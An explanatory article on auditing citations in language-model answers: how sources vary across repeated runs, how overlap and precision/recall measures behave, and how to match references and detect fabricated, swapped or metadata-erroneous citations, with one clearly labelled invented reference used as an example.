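# Telling benign citation variation from fabrication in language model answers

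## What a citation asserts, and how it can vary or fail

A citation links a statement to a work that supports it, so that a reader who doubts the statement can check that work. Large language models now attach citations to many of their answers. A model asked the same question twice may make the same statement but cite a different source the second time. This is often harmless, since most facts worth citing appear in more than one place. But sometimes the new source does not exist or has nothing to do with the statement.

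To cite a work after a statement is to assert that the work exists, that the reference as written identifies it, and that it supports the statement. A work can exist while the reference to it points to a different one. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found that one model gave the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular fat tissue but the number of an orthodontics paper in PubMed, the main public index of biomedical research. A source supports a claim when its content is enough to establish the claim, which is a stricter requirement than being on topic.

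A source may support one statement but not another, so the unit to check is the *claim–source pair*, which is one statement in an answer together with one source cited for it. A sentence with three sources makes three pairs.

Some researchers read a fourth assertion into a citation, that the model took the statement from the cited source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the citation marker "a promise about provenance". To test how often this assertion is false, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in the passages they gave to a model with a false one and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original fact had answered from memory. Across six fairly small models, this happened with 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims they could test, and the four larger models still attached citations to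 at least 89 percent of those claims. This matters more to people who study how models work than to a reader who wants to know whether an answer is sound, because a source that establishes a claim does so however the model came to cite it.

### Citing from memory and citing from retrieved pages

Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers and found two basic ways of producing citations. In the parametric way, the model relies only on its parameters, the numbers set during training. In the non-parametric way, it works with outside text. Usually a search engine fetches passages before the model starts writing. In other designs, the model searches while it writes, looks for supporting sources afterwards, or uses documents supplied by the user.

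A model citing from memory composes a reference as it composes any other sentence, piece by piece, from patterns in the text it learned from, so it can produce a plausible title that no one has ever published. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models without web search to supply it. In 55.4 percent of the 24,518 responses, the title matched nothing in four large bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 percent.

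Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2 percent, but about half of its responses were *declined answers*, which state that the model cannot give a reliable source. Of the references it did give, 21.3 percent were invented.

A model may cite a real paper but get some of its details wrong. Among the references in the study whose identifier worked and led to a real paper, 97.1 percent had the right journal and 95.8 percent the right year, but only 51.7 percent had the right list of authors. Typically the model got the first author right and made up the rest. A *metadata error* is a wrong detail in a reference that still identifies one real work. It should be corrected, but it is not a fabrication. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether the real papers supported the passages that cited them, so the share of fully sound references is presumably lower than these figures.

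Models that search the web usually cite sources that exist, because they have actual pages to cite. But Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten systems with web search, none newer than 2025, and found that 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses the systems cited did not open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Those addresses probably never existed. Others did not open but had an archived copy, which suggests that a real page has since gone offline.

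Retrieval does worst on support. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations, then used a *judge model*, a language model that checks sources or grades answers, to compare each statement with the page cited for it. For the leading commercial models of early 2026, at least 94 percent of the links worked and more than 80 percent of the pages were on topic, but the pages backed only 39 to 77 percent of the statements. The judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported, so these figures may somewhat understate support. Letting GPT-5.4 search more, with 150 tool calls instead of 2, cut its share of supported statements from 79 to 17 percent.

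A model with the right page in front of it can still cite the wrong one if it writes the answer first and then attaches whatever passage looks similar. Khan and Bhuyan asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about Ledger. They then pasted four words of that answer onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, left the Ledger article in place, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, this method moved between 9 and 15 percent of the model's citations.

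A system can also lose track of a source between finding it and writing the answer. Deep research systems, which write long reports from many web pages, divide the work among several model-driven agents. Some search, some take notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors in finished reports back to the agent that introduced them. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 84.7 percent of the errors arose at the orchestrator. About 31 percent of those were statements with no basis in the orchestrator's notes. In the rest, the statement had a basis in the notes, but the orchestrator had relied on notes without a source or had dropped some or all of the citations.

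### One claim, five answers

Two audits from 2026 indicate how many invented references end up in published papers. Maxim Topaz's team at Columbia University published the first in *The Lancet* in May. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in open-access biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The team probably missed many, because it checked only references with an identifier it could look up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers more fields and estimates that there were 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 alone. The estimate is based on how far the share of untraceable references had risen above its level before chatbots, and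 it assumes that the trend up to August held until December.

Suppose someone asks a model five times what share of biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited at least one work that does not exist. The model gives the correct figure, about one in 277, every time but cites different sources.

Answer A cites Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), a news report that contains the figure. Answer B cites the CIDRAP report, which contains it too. The two answers have no source in common and both are fine. This is *benign variation*: a difference in cited sources, or in how they are written, where every source exists and supports its claim. The two reports are *equivalent sources*, since each establishes the claim on its own. (They are not independent evidence. Both rest on the same letter in *The Lancet*.)

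Answer C cites "Marchetti and Osei, Phantom References in the Indexed Medical Literature, *Journal of Research Verification*, 2026". The authors, the article and the journal are all made up for this example. A *fabricated source* is a cited work or page that has never existed. A page that went offline last year is therefore not a fabrication, and neither is a real work that no index lists, though it can look like one. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that their test of 26 models could have misclassified a few such works, and Zhao and colleagues found untraceable references from well before chatbots, many of them the result of formatting errors. A source that the available checks can neither find nor rule out is an *unverifiable source*.

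Answer D cites a real paper on the right subject, by Zhao and colleagues. The paper includes a figure for biomedical papers, 0.27 percent, that a hurried reader might accept. But that figure is an estimated share of references in August 2025, and the claim is about the share of papers in early 2026. This is a *swapped source*, a real source attached to a claim it does not support. The term also covers two sources swapped with each other within one answer.

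A swapped source can be much closer to the correct one than this one is. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) is the university's own announcement of the Lancet audit, so it would be natural to cite for the one-in-277 figure. But it gives a rate of about 57 fake citations per 10,000 papers, not the share of papers affected, which is one in 277, or about 36 per 10,000. That share can't be calculated from the rate because one paper can contain several fakes. Retraction Watch is a sound source for the one-in-277 figure but not for the total number of fabricated references, which it misprints as 4,406.

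Answer E gives the figure without a source. It is an *uncited answer*, one that gives no source for any of its claims. It differs from a declined answer, in which the model at least tells the reader that it has no source.

Can one tell these cases apart by comparing the lists of sources? The usual measure for such a comparison is the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of sources two answers share divided by the number of distinct sources in both together:

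J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

If one answer cites two works and another cites one of those plus a third, they share one source out of three, so the overlap is 1/3. The overlap is zero for all ten pairs of the five answers above. By this measure, the two sound answers differ from each other as much as either differs from the answer citing the invented article. High overlap doesn't show that a source is real either, because two answers that both cited only the invented Marchetti and Osei article would overlap completely.

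So each claim–source pair must be checked against the world, first by looking for the work (various tools can help) and then by reading it. The results can be used to calculate two other measures. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claims. Of the claims that need a source, *citation recall* is the share that the cited works fully support. If an answer has four such claims and only one citation, which fully supports the first claim, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/4.

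| Answer | Source cited | Does it exist? | Does it support the claim? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Retraction Watch | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| B | CIDRAP | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| C | Marchetti and Osei (invented) | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| D | Zhao and colleagues | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| E | none | – | – | undefined | 0 |

Precision and recall are the same for the two sound answers, as they should be. They are also the same for the invented article and the misused real paper, so telling these two apart requires a separate record of whether the cited work exists. For the uncited answer, precision is zero divided by zero, so a scoring rule must include a way to handle that case.

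### What each mistake costs

A checker can let a fabricated source through, or it can condemn a sound one.

Fabricated citations that get through review tend to stay in the literature. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of non-existent citations pass the moderators of arXiv, a large server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals, where 85.3 percent of those references remained. At the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing, and other papers had already begun to cite some of the fakes. Expertise gives little protection against them. Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI tool had inserted a fake citation into one of his own manuscripts,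 and that it passed several rounds of review before an editor noticed. The fakes also make later checks harder, because they can end up in the databases used for checking. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists.

The opposite mistake, rejecting a valid citation, gets less attention. Many benchmarks record a single *gold source* for each question, the one their creators consider right to cite. If the gold source for the example were the Retraction Watch report, a strict grader would fail the answer that cites CIDRAP, although nothing is wrong with it. Training a model on those grades would teach it to guess the gold source.

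The stakes are higher for human authors. In a commentary on the Lancet audit, two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argued that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz disagrees, telling Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough when one or two fake references are incidental to the findings. arXiv has already introduced sanctions for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

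Yet the software that flags references is sometimes wrong. CIDRAP puts the precision of the Lancet team's system at 91 percent, so about one flag in eleven was false. In the team's later audit of science and engineering papers, experts reviewed 400 flagged references and confirmed 85.8 percent as fabricated, leaving about one in seven unconfirmed, according to the press release *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026). Most of the papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two flagged references, so if retraction were automatic, a paper could be retracted because of a single false flag.

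## How much sources change when the same question is asked again

An auditor of a model's citations starts by asking each question several times, each time in a new conversation, and measuring how much the cited sources differ. The result shows how much variation is normal for that system and that kind of question. Without this baseline, any change of sources can look suspicious.

### Setting up the runs

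The auditor has to decide what counts as the same source. Two answers that cite different articles from one newspaper share a site but not a page. Most of the measurements below count sites, because they come from people who study which businesses and publishers AI search products favour. Counting pages is better for checking citations, since one page on a site can support a claim that another page does not. Counting claim–source pairs is stricter still, because two runs share a pair only if they make the same statement and cite the same page for it. The auditor should therefore first pick out the statements that both runs make. Otherwise a change in what the answers say will look like a change in sources.

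The Jaccard overlap also falls when one run cites more sources than the other. If one answer cites five pages and the next cites the same five and fifteen others, the overlap is only 0.25. One remedy is to divide the number of shared sources by the length of the shorter list, which gives 1 here. Another is to cut both lists to the same length. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) uses both remedies to compare the web and app versions of four Chinese products. With lists of equal length, the two versions had a site overlap of 0.19 for Qwen, 0.31 for Tencent Yuanbao, 0.51 for DeepSeek and 0.55 for Doubao. A product's website and app can evidently behave like different systems, so an auditor should use the same one for every run, with the same language and country.

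Ten runs of a question give 45 pairs of answers to compare, which is usually enough. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put 32 German questions to four AI search products up to ten times each in *Don't Measure Once*, then tested how many of the sources found in ten runs would have turned up in fewer. They recommend at least eight runs where sources matter. Because they compared only against the sources found in ten runs, even eight can miss most of the sources a product might cite.

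Beyond that point, adding questions is probably more useful than adding runs. The average overlap was above 0.8 on some of their questions and below 0.2 on others, so the result of a five-question audit depends mostly on which five the auditor picked.

The runs should follow each other within minutes or hours, so that the web has little time to change. The auditor can repeat the whole set on a later day to see whether time makes a difference. The auditor should also check that each repeat is a new run and not a stored result. In the data for Tannenbaum's *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), the citations for 4 June and 5 June were identical. The collection system may have reused stored results, so Tannenbaum left that comparison out.

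### What repeated runs have found

A deep research system had the lowest overlap within a single product. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent one open-ended question about cybersecurity to Google's system ten times in April 2026. The reports were about 5,300 words long and cited a median of 79 pages each. The median overlap in cited pages between pairs of reports was just over 0.01, or about one or two shared pages for lists of this length.

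The reports overlapped more in what they wrote about. Pykälä and Kaski extracted the names in each report, such as companies, countries, hacker groups and products, and found a median overlap of 0.12. Countries and hacker groups recurred most, probably because there are few well-known ones. Security products and techniques hardly recurred. For most kinds of name, the tenth report still added about as many new ones as the earlier reports had.

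They also paired each name with the page cited nearest after it, which comes close to comparing claim–source pairs. The median overlap was 0.0073, and two reports typically shared four such pairs out of 678. Two reports can say different things about the same company, so the overlap of true claim–source pairs would presumably be lower. These figures come from one system and one question, and another question might give quite different results.

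AI search products write shorter answers, and their sources overlap more, at least when counted by site. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent three products 200 questions on each of three consumer topics, once a day for nine days. Sielinski works for IQRush, a vendor in this field. In a larger study, *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions 50 times each from each of two countries, collecting 60,000 responses. The 50 runs usually took less than ten minutes.

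| Product | Schulte and colleagues | Sielinski | Busch-Geertsema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (SearchGPT in Sielinski) | 0.23 | 0.33–0.40 | 0.54 |
| Gemini | 0.51 | 0.29–0.31 | 0.38 |
| Perplexity | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Sielinski's figures are medians for each topic, and the others are means. The studies disagree even on which product is the most consistent. Perplexity's overlap is 0.28 in one and 0.85 in another. Some of this difference must come from the questions, which vary in language and subject, and some from how sources were counted. Schulte and colleagues sometimes describe their sources as sites and sometimes as pages, while Busch-Geertsema and colleagues counted every source Perplexity displayed, because it doesn't mark which ones it cites. An auditor therefore can't take a baseline from the literature and has to measure one on the questions being audited.

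A tool that searches a fixed collection is sometimes steadier. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) asked Asta, which searches an index of scholarly papers, the same ten questions twice, four days apart. Depending on the question, between 34.2 and 95.5 percent of the references from the first round reappeared in the second. If both rounds had cited the same number of papers, the Jaccard overlap would be roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

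Different products cite almost none of the same sources for the same question. Tannenbaum put 15 questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google and Perplexity on the same day in June 2026. When two products answered the same question, their page overlap averaged 0.0079 and their site overlap 0.0265, and they shared no page in 84.9 percent of cases. On the ten questions that all four products answered, no two products shared a page among their first five citations.

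When the same product was compared with itself a day later, the page overlap was 0.33, about 42 times as high. Tannenbaum founded a company that sells software for tracking visibility in AI search. The 15 questions were about that kind of software, so the exact figures may not hold for other subjects, but the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Answers to the same question seem to depend only weakly on which sites they cite. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues chose questions that call for a list, such as the main crops grown in the United States, and scored the similarity of two lists from 0 to 1, with the top of the list counting most. When two ChatGPT answers used the same search query, their similarity averaged 0.82 if they cited the same sites and 0.77 if they cited different ones. "Different" presumably means not identical, so some of those answers still had sites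 in common. But the correlation between shared sites and similar answers was also weak on all three products, between 0.06 and 0.11.

So the sources can change a good deal while the answer stays much the same. This could happen because many sites carry the same information, or because the model answered from memory and then attached whatever the search returned, as the models tested by Abbas and colleagues sometimes did. The similarity scores cannot show which explanation applies or whether the answers were right.

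### Why the sources change

A language model chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one. In a system that searches the web, a small difference in the model's wording can change the search query, which changes the pages retrieved and then the next search.

Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, model this process as a loop in which the agent writes a search query, receives results, summarises them, and updates what it treats as established. Randomness can enter through the query, the summary or the update. The web can also add randomness, which they minimised by using a search service designed to return the same results for the same query and by finishing all runs within 50 hours.

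The researchers then raised the temperature in one step of the loop at a time, kept the other steps at zero, and ran each of 20 questions ten times. Their measure of variation is roughly the chance that a page cited in one run is missing from another. It averaged 0.50 with a moderate temperature in the first step only, and 0.31 with the same temperature in the third step only, where a difference has fewer later steps in which to grow.

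Randomness in the update had a slightly larger effect than randomness in the summary or the query. Raising the temperature for the update gave a citation variation of 0.48, averaged over all settings, compared with 0.43 for the summary and 0.41 for the query. The update also influences what the agent searches for next, so these causes are hard to separate completely.

When Zhai and colleagues used a larger model through a commercial provider, setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in citations, which was 0.62 at temperature zero and 0.61 at temperature one. Some randomness can remain at temperature zero because providers process many users' requests together, and the output can depend slightly on which requests share a batch. Redesigning the agent worked better. The researchers made it write its notes and reasoning in a fixed format and, early on, keep only the search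 queries that several attempts had in common. The variation fell from 0.62 to 0.43, and accuracy rose from 24 to 36 percent, although with 20 questions some of that gain may be luck.

The search query seems to matter in commercial products as well. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recorded the queries reported by two of the products they studied. Perplexity used the same query in all 50 runs for 298 of 400 combinations of question and country, while ChatGPT did so for only 2. Perplexity also had the higher site overlap, 0.85 against 0.54. The two products differ in many other ways, so this is suggestive at most. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well models find and organise papers, provides similar evidence. Scores barely changed across three runs when every run received the same papers, but they varied more when the models had to search for themselves.

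Changes to the web explain little of the variation over a few days. Schulte and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the subject, between runs less than 24 hours apart, and 0.34 to 0.42 between one day and the next. These ranges are only roughly comparable because the two analyses treated runs without sources differently. Sielinski saved the text of the cited pages each day and found that most pages had not changed, although the citations had. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected the answers to each question within a few minutes, and answers further apart in that time were no less similar. None of these studies compared answers several months apart, by which time pages have gone offline and new ones have appeared.

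The remaining cause is the number of sources that could support an answer. Zhai and colleagues' main experiment used questions with definite answers. A run cited six or seven pages, and more than half of them reappeared in another run. Pykälä and Kaski asked an open-ended question, and almost no page reappeared. In the first study, the individual facts in the reports varied more than the citations, but in the second, the citations varied more than the names. The likely reason for these differences is that only a few pages answer a narrow question, while thousands can answer a broad one.

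### How many sources a given overlap implies

Suppose that N sources would serve equally well and that each run picks k of them at random. Any source in one run then has a k/N chance of turning up in the next. Since a run has k sources, the expected number that two runs share is

k × k/N = k²/N

If each run cites k = 5 sources drawn at random from N = 50 good ones, two runs share 25/50, or half a source, on average. In 58 percent of cases they share none. The average Jaccard overlap is about 0.06.

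The calculation also works backwards. If two lists of k sources share s of them, they contain 2k − s distinct sources, so the Jaccard overlap is J = s/(2k − s). Solving for s gives

s = 2kJ/(1 + J)

and the size of the pool is N = k²/s. For the deep research reports, k is 79 and J is about 0.01, so s is about 1.6 and N is about 4,000. This is a rough figure, because it depends on one or two shared pages. If the typical two reports shared exactly two pages, the pool would be about 3,100, and if they shared one it would be about 6,200.

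The formula estimates that the system draws on four thousand pages about cybersecurity, which is an unsurprising number. This is not the number of pages that support any one claim, since the reports were largely about different companies and products. The estimate also counts pages regardless of their quality.

The formula assumes that every source is equally likely to appear, but Sielinski found that a few sites receive a large share of the citations and many others receive very few. Suppose that a system always cites the same two sources and picks three more at random from another 48. Two runs will share 2 + 9/48 sources on average, or about 2.2, compared with 0.5 if all five were picked at random from the full 50. With an overlap of 2.2, the formula would give a pool of about 11 sources instead of 50.

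If the runs are independent and the system stays the same, favouring some sources can only raise the expected overlap between runs, so the calculated pool size is a minimum. Reused results also make the pool look smaller. A page with several web addresses makes it look larger, because a strict comparison counts each address as a separate page.

The size of the pool also differs from question to question. If it were fixed, answers with more citations would overlap more, because each would cover a larger part of the pool. Sielinski found no such trend. On Gemini, the overlap stayed near 0.30 whether an answer had 10 citations or 70. Presumably, questions that get more citations also have larger pools.

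Comparisons between products break the assumption in another way, because each product has its own pool. Tannenbaum calculated that the four products' overlap would have averaged 0.127 if they had drawn at random from all the pages they cited between them. The actual overlap for the same questions was 0.0072. This calculation counts only pages that at least one product cited that day, so a much larger common pool could also explain a low overlap.

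The day-to-day figures make it unlikely that ChatGPT and Perplexity draw on the same pool of pages. ChatGPT cited about 18 pages per question and had an overlap of 0.17 with itself a day later, which implies a pool of about 60 pages. Perplexity cited 10 pages per question and had an overlap of 0.55, which implies a pool of about 14. If Perplexity's pages came from the same 60, the two products would share about three pages per question (18 × 10/60), but they shared none on 11 of 13 questions.

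Low overlap is therefore normal for these systems and is weak evidence of fabrication at best. Suppose one model invents five new references every time, and another picks five real ones at random from a pool of 50. The first never repeats a source, but the second also shares no sources between two runs 58 percent of the time. Seeing no overlap therefore raises the odds that the references are invented by a factor of only 1.7. If the pool holds 4,000 sources, the second model shares none 99.4 percent of the time, so seeing no overlap barely changes the odds. High overlap doesn't rule out fabrication either, since a model can repeat an invented reference.

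Low overlap between runs is a stronger sign of error when few sources could support the claim. If only the text of one law can establish a claim and the model cites a different source in each run, most of those sources must be wrong, unless they are copies of the same text at different web addresses.

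## Deciding whether two references name the same work

To measure the overlaps in the previous section, an auditor has to know when two references name the same work. If one run cites the preprint of a paper and the next cites the journal version, a plain comparison treats them as different works. The same problem arises when the auditor looks for a reference in an index of published works, because a real paper can seem to be missing if the model shortened its title. So before counting anything, the auditor has to merge references that differ only in harmless ways, without merging references to different works.

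### Differences to merge before counting

An auditor can remove most harmless differences by rewriting every reference in one standard form, a step called normalisation. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the titles and lead authors of 931 papers and asked for the full reference to each in BibTeX, a file format for reference lists. Before comparing the answers with the correct records, they put titles in lower case, removed formatting commands, ignored accents in surnames, and reduced each DOI (the permanent identifier of a published work) to its bare form. Rules like these settled 93.6 percent of the comparisons, and the rest needed a judgement.

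Journal and conference names need a lookup table because resemblance is a poor guide to whether two names match. "Proc. NeurIPS" and "Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems" refer to the same conference, while *Physical Review A* and *Physical Review B* are different journals. Rao and Callison-Burch listed 141 names for 40 journals and conferences. With this table, 99 of 2,793 comparisons failed, and they judged only 5 of those failures to be formatting differences. The others were mostly real mistakes, such as *JCO Oncology Practice* for the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*.

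To compare web addresses, the auditor can drop tracking codes and trailing slashes and follow redirects to the final page. Some sites need their own rules. For example, Rao and Callison-Burch's lookup tool converts links to an arXiv paper's PDF, or to its page on either of two other sites, into the address of the paper's arXiv abstract page.

How often preprints matter depends on the field. Among the 997 papers that Rao and Callison-Burch first sampled, 45 percent of those on quantum computing had both a preprint and a published version, compared with under 1 percent in medicine. They accept a detail if it matches any version of the paper, which only works with a complete list of versions. They took their list from OpenAlex, a large open index of research, which listed a preprint for 5 of 247 AI papers. That must be far too few, since most AI researchers post preprints. As a result, they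 seem to have marked some correct references wrong. For example, one reference cited the arXiv preprint of a paper that later appeared at the conference ICML, and they counted its venue as an error.

Merging versions makes sense for counting works, but a figure can change between the preprint and the final paper, so the later check on support should use the version the answer cites.

An auditor can easily handle shortened author lists by comparing the names given with the beginning of the true list. Topaz and colleagues did this in their test of 26 models. They required the names to match the true authors in order, by surname and first initial, but allowed the list to stop early, so "Smith, J. et al." would pass if J. Smith were the first author.

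### How alike two titles are

Titles can still differ by a typo or a missing word after normalisation. One way to measure the difference is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one title into the other. Topaz and colleagues used a close relative of it from Python's standard library, which finds the stretches of text that two titles share and calculates

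similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of characters in the shared stretches and T is the total number of characters in both titles. Identical titles score 1. They treated any score of 0.90 or more as a possible match, then reviewed each possible match by hand.

The review is needed because the cut-off can err in both directions, as a real title shows. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined 100 references that the detection company GPTZero had flagged in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One of them cites "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning", a real paper. Without punctuation, the title has 71 characters. If a model wrote "hard" instead of "soft", 67 characters would still match, and the similarity would be 134/142, or 0.94. The altered title would pass the cut-off, although it names no real paper.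 If the model left off the last four words instead, the similarity would be 82/112, or 0.73, and a usable reference would fail.

The best cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong match would do. When Rao and Callison-Burch compiled their correct records, they required 85 percent of the words in the titles to overlap, because a wrong match would have put an error in the answer key. When they later gave models a database record to help correct the models' own references, they required only 30 percent, because they also told the models to compare the titles and ignore a record for a different paper.

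None of this works for identifiers. Two DOIs from the same publisher can share most of their characters and lead to different papers, while the DOIs of a preprint and its published version can look completely different. The judge model that Rao and Callison-Burch used for hard cases wrongly matched DOIs of the first kind and wrongly rejected DOIs of the second. The auditor should open the DOI and see what it leads to.

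### A score that combines title, authors and year

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scored each reference against the closest record in an index:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title + 0.2 × authors + 0.2 × year)

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The title part is the Jaccard overlap of the words in the two titles. The author part measures how well the surnames agree, and the year part depends on whether the years match. A score of 80 or more is a "confirmed" match, and a score from 65 to 79 is a "probable" one.

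We can score the MuSR reference by hand. It lists four authors, Zayne Sprague, Xi Ye, Kyle Richardson and Greg Durrett, and gives the venue as the EMNLP conference in 2023. MuSR appeared at ICLR in 2024. Richardson is not one of its authors, and the reference omits two people who are. Suppose the author part of the score is the share of listed names that are right, and the year counts only if it is exact.

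| Part | Agreement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 10 of 10 words | 60 |
| Authors | 3 of 4 names | 15 |
| Year | 2023 against 2024 | 0 |
| Total | | 75 |

The reference scores below 80. But the preprint dates from 2023, so the same reference scores 20 points higher, at 95, when compared with a record of the preprint. The wrong conference does not affect either score, because the scoring leaves out the venue.

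The weights have some odd consequences. A reference with the right title and year scores 80, and so counts as confirmed, even if every author is wrong. If the authors and year are right, the titles must share at least two thirds of their words to reach 80 (60 × 2/3 + 40 = 80). The MuSR title without its last four words keeps 6 of its 10 words and scores 76, so it fails, while the version with "hard" for "soft" scores 89 and passes.

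### What the cut-off did to one study

Naser tested ten small and mid-sized models without web search on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models listed the most important papers on each topic and, in response to separate prompts, the most significant recent ones. They answered each prompt three times, which let Naser test whether repeated references are more often real. In another part of the study, the models picked five papers from a list in the prompt. Naser looked up the resulting 69,557 references in the indexes Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

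In a control, the prompt told the models to explain each topic without citing any papers, and they cited none. Naser takes this as a sign that models invent references only on request, but it is only weak evidence of what they would do without that instruction.

With a cut-off of 80, 41.7 percent of the references (29,028) count as hallucinated, but 58.3 percent of those scored between 65 and 79. When Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from this band, it found 71 to be real. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces the number counted as hallucinated to 12,089, or 17.4 percent of all references.

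GPT-4.1-mini also judged 8 of 75 sampled references scoring below 65 to be real. If the samples are representative, about 900 references in the 65–79 band and about 10,800 below it are not real, for a total of 11,700, or 16.8 percent. The lower cut-off therefore gives about the right overall rate, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. By the same estimate, around 60 percent of the references behind the 41.7 percent figure were real. These estimates could be off by a few percentage points, since the samples are small and the judge was a small model.

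Neither rate measures how often these models invent references from memory. At the cut-off of 80, the rate was 74.1 percent for requests for recent papers and 55.0 percent for requests for important ones. Both are above the overall 41.7 percent, so the rate must have been much lower for many other references, presumably those the models picked from the supplied list.

The cut-off also affects which models look best:

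| Model | Hallucinated at 80 | Rank | Hallucinated at 65 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 1 | 9.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 2 | 17.8% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 3 | 14.0% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 4 | 11.8% | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 5 | 16.7% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 6 | 23.8% | 10 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 7 | 18.1% | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 8 | 19.2% | 8 |
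| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 9 | 18.0% | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 10 | 22.8% | 9 |

Llama 4 Maverick's rate is three times GPT-5-mini's at a cut-off of 80, but the two are 2.5 points apart at 65. The worst model's rate is five times the best model's at 80 and about two and a half times at 65. Some of the changes in rank mean little, since the models in fifth, sixth and seventh place at 65 are within 0.3 points of each other.

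The models' ranks change with the cut-off because the models fail in different ways. About 65 percent of Maverick's failures at a cut-off of 80 scored between 65 and 79, a range where nearly all the sampled references were real. For GPT-5-nano the share was 23 percent. Its failures were more often titles that only loosely resembled any real paper's, and no reasonable cut-off would count those as matches. Anyone comparing models should report the rates at two cut-offs, or at least check by hand a sample of references that score just below the cut-off.

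### Labelling each part of a reference

Labelling each field of a reference separately shows which part is wrong, unlike a total score. Rao and Callison-Burch labelled nine fields, including the title, authors, year, pages and DOI, as correct, partially correct, missing, fabricated, substituted or not applicable. A substituted value comes from a real but wrong source, usually another paper, which suggests that the model found the wrong record. A fabricated value has no identifiable source, which suggests that the model made it up.

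The judge model labeled a value "partially correct" if it overlapped meaningfully with any version of the right paper. Without such overlap, the model labeled the value "substituted" if it clearly came from a different work and "fabricated" otherwise.

Across the three models, 83.6 percent of the fields were correct, 10.1 percent missing, 3.5 percent partially correct, 1.8 percent fabricated and 1.0 percent substituted. Only 50.9 percent of the references were correct in every field.

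A reference can contain a fabricated field and still name a real work. Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct title, authors, year and venue for a well-known paper on social circles but listed its pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. The page numbers count as fabricated, but readers can still find the paper, so the reference has a metadata error.

GPT-5 made a different mistake with a paper on urinary tract cancer. It cited another paper on the same disease, by the same first author and from the same year. The title, journal and DOI were labeled "substituted", while the volume, issue and page numbers were labeled "fabricated", even though they fit the journal GPT-5 had named. The labels make more sense when read together.

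Errors in the fields of a citation tend to occur together. When the venue was wrong, the DOI was wrong 98 percent of the time, and when the year was wrong, the venue was wrong 87 percent of the time. A wrong title was less informative, since the authors were also wrong in only 33 percent of those cases. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore suggest checking the authors, venue and year first to detect a reference to the wrong paper.

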